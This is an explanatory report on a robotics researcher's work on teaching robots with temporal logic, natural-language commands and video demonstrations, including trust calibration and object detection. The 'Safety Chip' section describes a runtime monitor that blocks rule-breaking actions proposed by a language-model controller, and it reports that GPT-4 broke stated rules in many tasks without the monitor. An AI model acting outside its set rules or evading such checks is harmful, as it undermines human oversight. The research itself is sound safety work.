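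Neither this planner nor one that only avoided contact caused unsafe collisions in simulation. The new planner reached its goal in fewer steps, though each step took longer to compute. The researchers then had a robot put a sleeveless jacket on one person's arm. When the robot had to stay within 8 centimeters of the arm, the new planner finished in 29.30 seconds and the avoidance-only planner in 223.52. Li and colleagues found the two about equally efficient with a looser limit of 9 centimeters, so the benefit seems to depend on how tight the space is. The test is weak evidence about dressing people in general, because it involved only one person and the planner assumed that person's elbow would stay straight.

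### Shah's views on trust and control

Shah wrote in the research statement that a lack of trust is a major obstacle to the wide use of robots, leading people to misuse them or not use them at all. He aimed for *calibrated* trust, which matches what the robot can do. He expected it to come from robots that learn from few examples and whose learned behavior people can understand. He also noted that trust changes over time and planned to model how an expert's trust develops after a robot enters service. The table-setting study measured what the robot learned but not how much its teachers trusted it.

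Shah told MIT News in 2020 that he wanted to "put programming in the hands of domain experts", so that factory workers could teach robots assembly tasks and people at home could teach them chores. He also wanted robots to follow spoken corrections such as "place the knife before the fork here instead", which give a robot far more information than a yes or no.

According to the MIT News article, designers choose one of the four PUnS criteria before training, depending on how serious a failure would be. They might limit the chance of failure in a safety-critical job and allow more flexibility elsewhere. This is the reporter's account, not a quotation from Shah, but it fits how the method works. The expert who teaches the task may therefore not be the person who decides how much risk the robot takes.

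When asked whether the technique might suit battlefield robots, Shah told AFCEA that it was "unclear right now" because fast planning is difficult. He does not discuss AI risk or governance in either interview or the research statement.

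## What has he worked on since leaving MIT?

In Shah's doctoral work, the robot learned rules from demonstrations and yes-or-no answers, and it had to learn from scratch how to follow each new set. At Brown, he worked on reusing skills a robot already has and on letting people state the rules in ordinary English. His 2026 paper from the RAI Institute addresses the more basic problem of how a robot recognizes the objects in a demonstration.

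### Reusing skills on new tasks

A robot that has learned to fetch parts in one order should not need more training to fetch them in another. But Liu, Shah and colleagues (2022) point out in *LTL-Transfer* that most reinforcement learning methods for LTL start over with every formula. One way around this is to learn a separate skill for each object and run the skills in the required order, but a skill can break one of the task's rules along the way. For example, a robot in a Minecraft-like grid world might already be able to fetch an axe and wood, and its new task might be to collect wood but never before the axe. If its usual route to the axe crosses a square with wood on it, the robot will collect the wood too early and fail the task.

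LTL-Transfer therefore records what each skill avoids as well as what it achieves. The program converts each training formula into an automaton, a chart of the stages of a task with arrows for the events that lead from one stage to the next. A standard learning algorithm has already found a way of acting at each stage. The program runs each of these from every square on the map and counts how often it leads along each arrow. This gives a library of skills, each with a condition that holds while the skill runs, a condition it brings about, and a probability of success from each starting square.

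For a new task, the program builds the automaton and deletes every arrow that no stored skill can follow safely. It then runs the skill most likely to take the next step along some remaining path to the finish. If that skill makes no progress, the program drops it and tries another. The program stops when no skills are left.

After training on 50 formulas, LTL-Transfer completed over 90% of 500 new ones and never took an action that made a task impossible to finish. Strict orderings such as "no wood before the axe" were the hardest. When the robot could repair a wrong order by going back for the wood, both LTL-Transfer and LTL2Action, an earlier method that represents formulas with a neural network, succeeded almost every time. On tasks that a wrong move could ruin, LTL2Action did worse than LTL-Transfer, failing about as often as random moves did. The comparison is slightly unfair to LTL2Action,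 because methods of that kind normally train on far more than 50 formulas.

The team also tried LTL-Transfer on Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with an arm. In simulation, the program learned to take a book to one desk and a bottle of juice to another. Spot then completed eight new deliveries in a mock household, such as taking both items to the same desk. It correctly stopped on two other tasks that had to be done in a strict order. One of them required avoiding the juice until the book was on its desk, and no stored skill guaranteed that.

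The program achieved its perfect safety record in a world where each move has only one possible outcome and the program can test each skill from every square. A real kitchen has far too many starting positions to test them all, so the program would have to estimate the probabilities from samples.

### From a sentence to a formula

LTL-Transfer still needs someone to write the formula. Lang2LTL, the system in the 2023 paper on natural-language commands, produces one from a sentence. It uses several language models in turn, as in this example:

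| Step | Method | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start with a command | | "Go to the store on Main Street, but only after visiting the bank" |
| Find the phrases that name places | GPT-4, prompted with examples | "the store on Main Street"; "the bank" |
| Match each phrase to the map | comparison of text embeddings | walmart; chase |
| Replace the places with letters | substitution | "Go to A, but only after visiting B" |
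| Translate into LTL | T5-Base, a small language model with extra training on this job | F A ∧ (¬A U B) |
| Put the places back | substitution | F walmart ∧ (¬walmart U chase) |

F means "eventually", U means "until" and ¬ means "not". Under the formula, the robot must eventually reach the Walmart but must not go there until it has been to the Chase bank. A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a phrase, so phrases with similar meanings have similar lists. The system compares the embedding of "the bank" with those of the map's entries and picks the closest entry.

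The letters let the system work in a new city without retraining. Because they replace the place names, the translator only has to learn how English expresses order, repetition and avoidance, and it can learn this from commands about any kind of place. Liu and colleagues collected 1,156 commands covering 15 common patterns and swapped the letters around to make 49,655 training examples.

They tested the system on 100 commands in each of 21 cities, using landmarks from the public map OpenStreetMap. It produced the right formula 81.83% of the time, much more often than an older translation system or GPT-4 prompted to do the whole job at once. The first two modules were each right about 98% of the time, so most of the errors probably came from the translation.

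However, the test commands were fairly similar to the training data. Their sentence patterns came from the team's own collection, and GPT-4 wrote the landmark descriptions. On commands that crowd workers wrote for an earlier study, Lang2LTL's accuracy fell to 49.40%, compared with 45.91% for the older system. That result is probably a better guide to how Lang2LTL would handle a stranger's phrasing. The translator also did worse on kinds of formula missing from its training data, which Liu and colleagues call an open challenge.

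In the robot test, Spot followed commands in two indoor spaces with eight landmarks each. Lang2LTL correctly translated 52 commands into formulas, including 12 commands that were impossible to carry out. For those 12, the planner found that no route satisfied the formula, and the robot stopped. Code as Policies, a system in which a language model writes Python code for the robot, behaved acceptably on 23 of the 52 and did not recognize the impossible ones.

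The 52 seems to count successes, not attempts, because the paper also mentions commands that failed because they were mistranslated. If so, the comparison favors Lang2LTL. Code as Policies handled paraphrases better. Lang2LTL also could not handle pronouns, and if a map had two Starbucks that fit the description, it picked one at random. Liu and colleagues suggest that the robot ask the user instead, much as Shah's table-setting robot asked its teacher.

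### Left, right and never

A 2024 follow-up, *Lang2LTL-2* by Liu, Shah and colleagues, handles descriptions such as "the red car to the right of the bakery". The paper still lists Shah at Brown, although he had apparently moved by then. The system adds a vision-language model (VLM), trained on images and text, to caption photographs of landmarks. The captions help with a red car, which a text map would not include. Text is still better for "the vegan restaurant", since a photograph of the front may not show what the kitchen serves.

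The program interprets "to the right of the bakery" by drawing a line from the bakery to the robot's starting point. Anything in the half-circle counterclockwise from that line counts as on the right if it is close enough. The program has similar rules for 18 other relations.

These relations also help when many landmarks look alike. The closest match to a phrase was correct 99.68% of the time in a city with nine landmarks, but only 78.35% of the time with 175. The program keeps the ten best matches, which almost always include the right one, and uses the spatial relation to choose among them. The full system was right on 93.53% of 21,780 commands in four cities, and Spot carried out 50 commands indoors and outdoors. People had written the spatial descriptions, but the sentence patterns again came from the 2023 collection. The 93.53% therefore mostly measures how well the system handles new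 places, not new ways of phrasing a command.

Shah also co-authored *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023), which applies the same translation method to prohibitions. The paper adds a separate program to a robot controlled by a language model to enforce rules such as "don't pick up the pie before putting the fish in the fridge". The program translates each rule into LTL, and an expert checks the formula. Whenever the language model proposes an action, the program works out whether it would break a rule. If so, the program blocks the action, and a language model explains the problem so that the robot's planner can try something else.

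The team tested this on household tasks in a simulator, with up to five rules per task. When the language model received the rules only in its instructions, it finished 96% of the tasks but obeyed every rule in only 62%. With the added program, it finished 98% and never broke a rule. On Spot, with up to ten rules, the safety rate was 34% without the program and 100% with it.

All these tests used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so we can infer little about current models from the 62% and 34%. The 100% depends less on the model, because the program checks every action, whichever model proposes it. A violation would require a wrong formula or a mistake about the state of the world, and the tests largely excluded both. For example, the simulator reported the exact state of every object, while a real robot has to work out from its sensors whether the fish is in the fridge.

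Without the expert's check, the safety rate in the household tasks fell to 94% and the completion rate to 88%, because some of the formulas were wrong. But the expert has to be able to read LTL, and Shah had aimed to let people teach robots without that kind of training. Yang and colleagues leave to future work a version for untrained users, in which the system would confirm each rule through dialogue.

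### Keeping soup on the spoon

The Brown systems decide where to go and what to pick up, and leave the movements to other software. *Temporal Logic Imitation* (Wang, Figueroa and colleagues, 2022), a collaboration with Shah's former group at MIT, connects the logic to the movements themselves. In the paper's example, a robot arm learns how to scoop soup after at most three demonstrations. If someone tips the spoon, a robot that only imitates the motion will carry the empty spoon to the bowl. This robot's sensors detect that the soup is gone, and an automaton built from an LTL formula, which an expert still has to supply, sends the arm back for more. The robot also learns from each spill roughly where the safe range of movement ends, and then stays inside it. Wang and colleagues proved that the robot will eventually complete the task if the disturbances are finite in number, the sensors are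 perfect and the safe regions have a simple convex shape. Six people disturbed the robot in 30 trials, and it succeeded in all of them.

### Objects that are hard to name

All of these methods assume that the robot can tell which object is which. In the dinner-table study, a motion-capture system identified the objects. The March 2026 paper *Show, Don't Tell* addresses this problem for objects the robot has never seen before. Its 19 authors are listed alphabetically, so the order doesn't show how much Shah contributed.

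The usual approach is to describe the object to a VLM, which then searches the camera image for it. This works for a mug, but much less well for a custom part or something a person has just built from a construction kit. For one such object, Akl and colleagues tried "green yellow red worm toy" and "eyes on red green yellow toy", and the models found it with neither description. Their system instead learns what the objects look like from a single video, about 15 seconds long, of someone sorting them into trays and baskets.

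The system first finds the objects. An existing model called HOIST-Former marks the pixels of anything the person is holding in each video frame. These images alone are poor training material because the hand covers much of the object, so a second model, SAMURAI, tracks each marked object forward and backward through the video, including the parts where nobody is touching it.

This produces far more tracks than objects, since every frame in which someone holds a toy starts new ones. To merge them, the program first groups the overlapping boxes in each frame. It then compares the groups that two tracks pass through over the whole video, and merges the tracks if those groups are similar enough. Two toys that touch briefly share a group only while they touch, so their tracks remain separate. The program measures similarity with the ratio Shah had used to compare LTL formulas, applied to groups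 instead of clauses.

This produces a set of labelled images without any hand labelling. The system uses them to train a small object detector, which takes three to four minutes on four graphics processors. Meanwhile, GPT-4o converts the video into a sequence of picks and places. Producing both the detector and the plan from the video takes four to seven minutes in total. Spot then searches the room, finds the objects with the new detector and sorts them as shown in the video.

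The system still uses words to find the trays and baskets. It locates them with an ordinary VLM because they are easy to name and the robot's basket may look different from the one in the video.

### How well the detector works

Akl and colleagues compared their detector with three VLMs on two sets of videos they had made and on Meccano, a public set of videos of people building a toy motorbike. Their main measure was mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds each object, labels it correctly and draws a tight box around it. They also reported F1 scores.

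| Test set | Precision measure: new detector | Precision measure: best VLM | F1: new detector | F1: best VLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-house 1 (12 objects) | 0.10 | 0.06 (RexOmni) | 0.92 | 0.98 (RexOmni) |
| In-house 2 (17 objects) | 0.15 | 0.09 (RexOmni) | 0.95 | 0.99 (RexOmni) |
| Meccano | 0.06 | 0.19 (GroundingDINO, human prompts) | 0.18 | 0.30 (RexOmni, human prompts) |

On the in-house videos, the new detector is better than RexOmni by one measure and slightly worse by the other. This is probably because RexOmni finds the objects but mixes them up, which is how Akl and colleagues describe its errors. Mixing up two toys is a serious mistake in sorting because each has its own tray. Speed also matters on a robot, and the new detector takes about a tenth of a second per image, while RexOmni takes one to two seconds.

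On Meccano, GroundingDINO won clearly with human-written prompts. People had tested those prompts on GroundingDINO, which gave it an advantage over the other VLMs. With prompts written by GPT-4o, its score fell to 0.00. So a person who spends time on the wording can still beat the automatic method, at least on some objects.

The automatic labels seem to be about as good as human ones. On the first in-house set, the detector scored 0.10 when trained on automatic labels and 0.11 when the same kind of detector was trained on hand-labelled images. On Meccano, it scored 0.06 with automatic labels and 0.04 with hand labels, possibly because the hand labels covered fewer frames.

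To test how hard it is to write a good prompt, the team gave 16 people five tries per object. They failed to find a working prompt 43% of the time for six objects made from construction kits, compared with 0.5% of the time for common objects such as a mug or a drill. Longer descriptions did not help, and the prompts that worked often compared the object to something familiar, such as a sled or a claw. The participants tested their prompts on GroundingDINO and an older detector called Detic. RexOmni did much better than GroundingDINO with automatic prompts on the first in-house set, so people may fail less often with newer models.

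The evidence from the robot is more limited. Akl and colleagues ran the sorting task several times but describe the results only in general terms. They report that Spot copied demonstrations with several picks and places, and that it missed or confused fewer objects than it did with VLMs. Demonstrators were told to touch each object only once, use one hand at a time and turn the object twice in front of the camera.

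An operator could also step in during the run. If the detector had learned an object from only a few angles, the operator might have to steer the robot until it saw the object from one of them. The operator could also correct the robot if it confused one object with another, discard false detections, lock a good detection in place, skip a step or confirm that a grasp had missed. The robot could succeed without this help, but the help made success more likely.

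### Words, examples and formulas

Lang2LTL and *Show, Don't Tell* solve different problems. Lang2LTL relies on language, which suits instructions like "only after the bank" that are hard to convey in a single demonstration. *Show, Don't Tell* moves away from language, which helps with objects that are hard to describe, such as a lump of colored plastic. A factory worker teaching a robot to assemble a new product would probably want to use both words and demonstrations.

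The 2026 system copies the picks and places in the order shown in the video. It does not learn rules, and it has no LTL formula or probability distribution over what the teacher might have meant. In that respect it does less than Shah's table-setting robot, although engineers had to define what a fork was for that robot.

Other researchers still combine LTL with language models. *ViTL* (2026) uses a language model to turn commands into LTL for a robot navigating an unknown environment, whereas Lang2LTL needed a map with labelled landmarks. *NL2HLTL2Plan*, a 2025 journal paper, applies a layered form of temporal logic to instructions for several robots. This approach is appealing because a planner can check a formula before the robot moves and stop if the task is impossible.

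Much of robot learning has taken a different approach. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and π0.6 and Google's Gemini Robotics, all from 2025, are end-to-end models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions without a separate formula in between, so nobody has to define "the fork is in its place" or write code to detect it. Akl and colleagues note that such models also handle object recognition but require training data collected on a robot, which their own detector does not.

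Without the formula, there is no explicit statement of the task to check the robot's behavior against. The two approaches are compatible in principle, since the program that Yang and colleagues built can block actions from any controller. The program would still need access to the controller's next action before the robot carried it out, and reliable detectors for every fact used in its rules.
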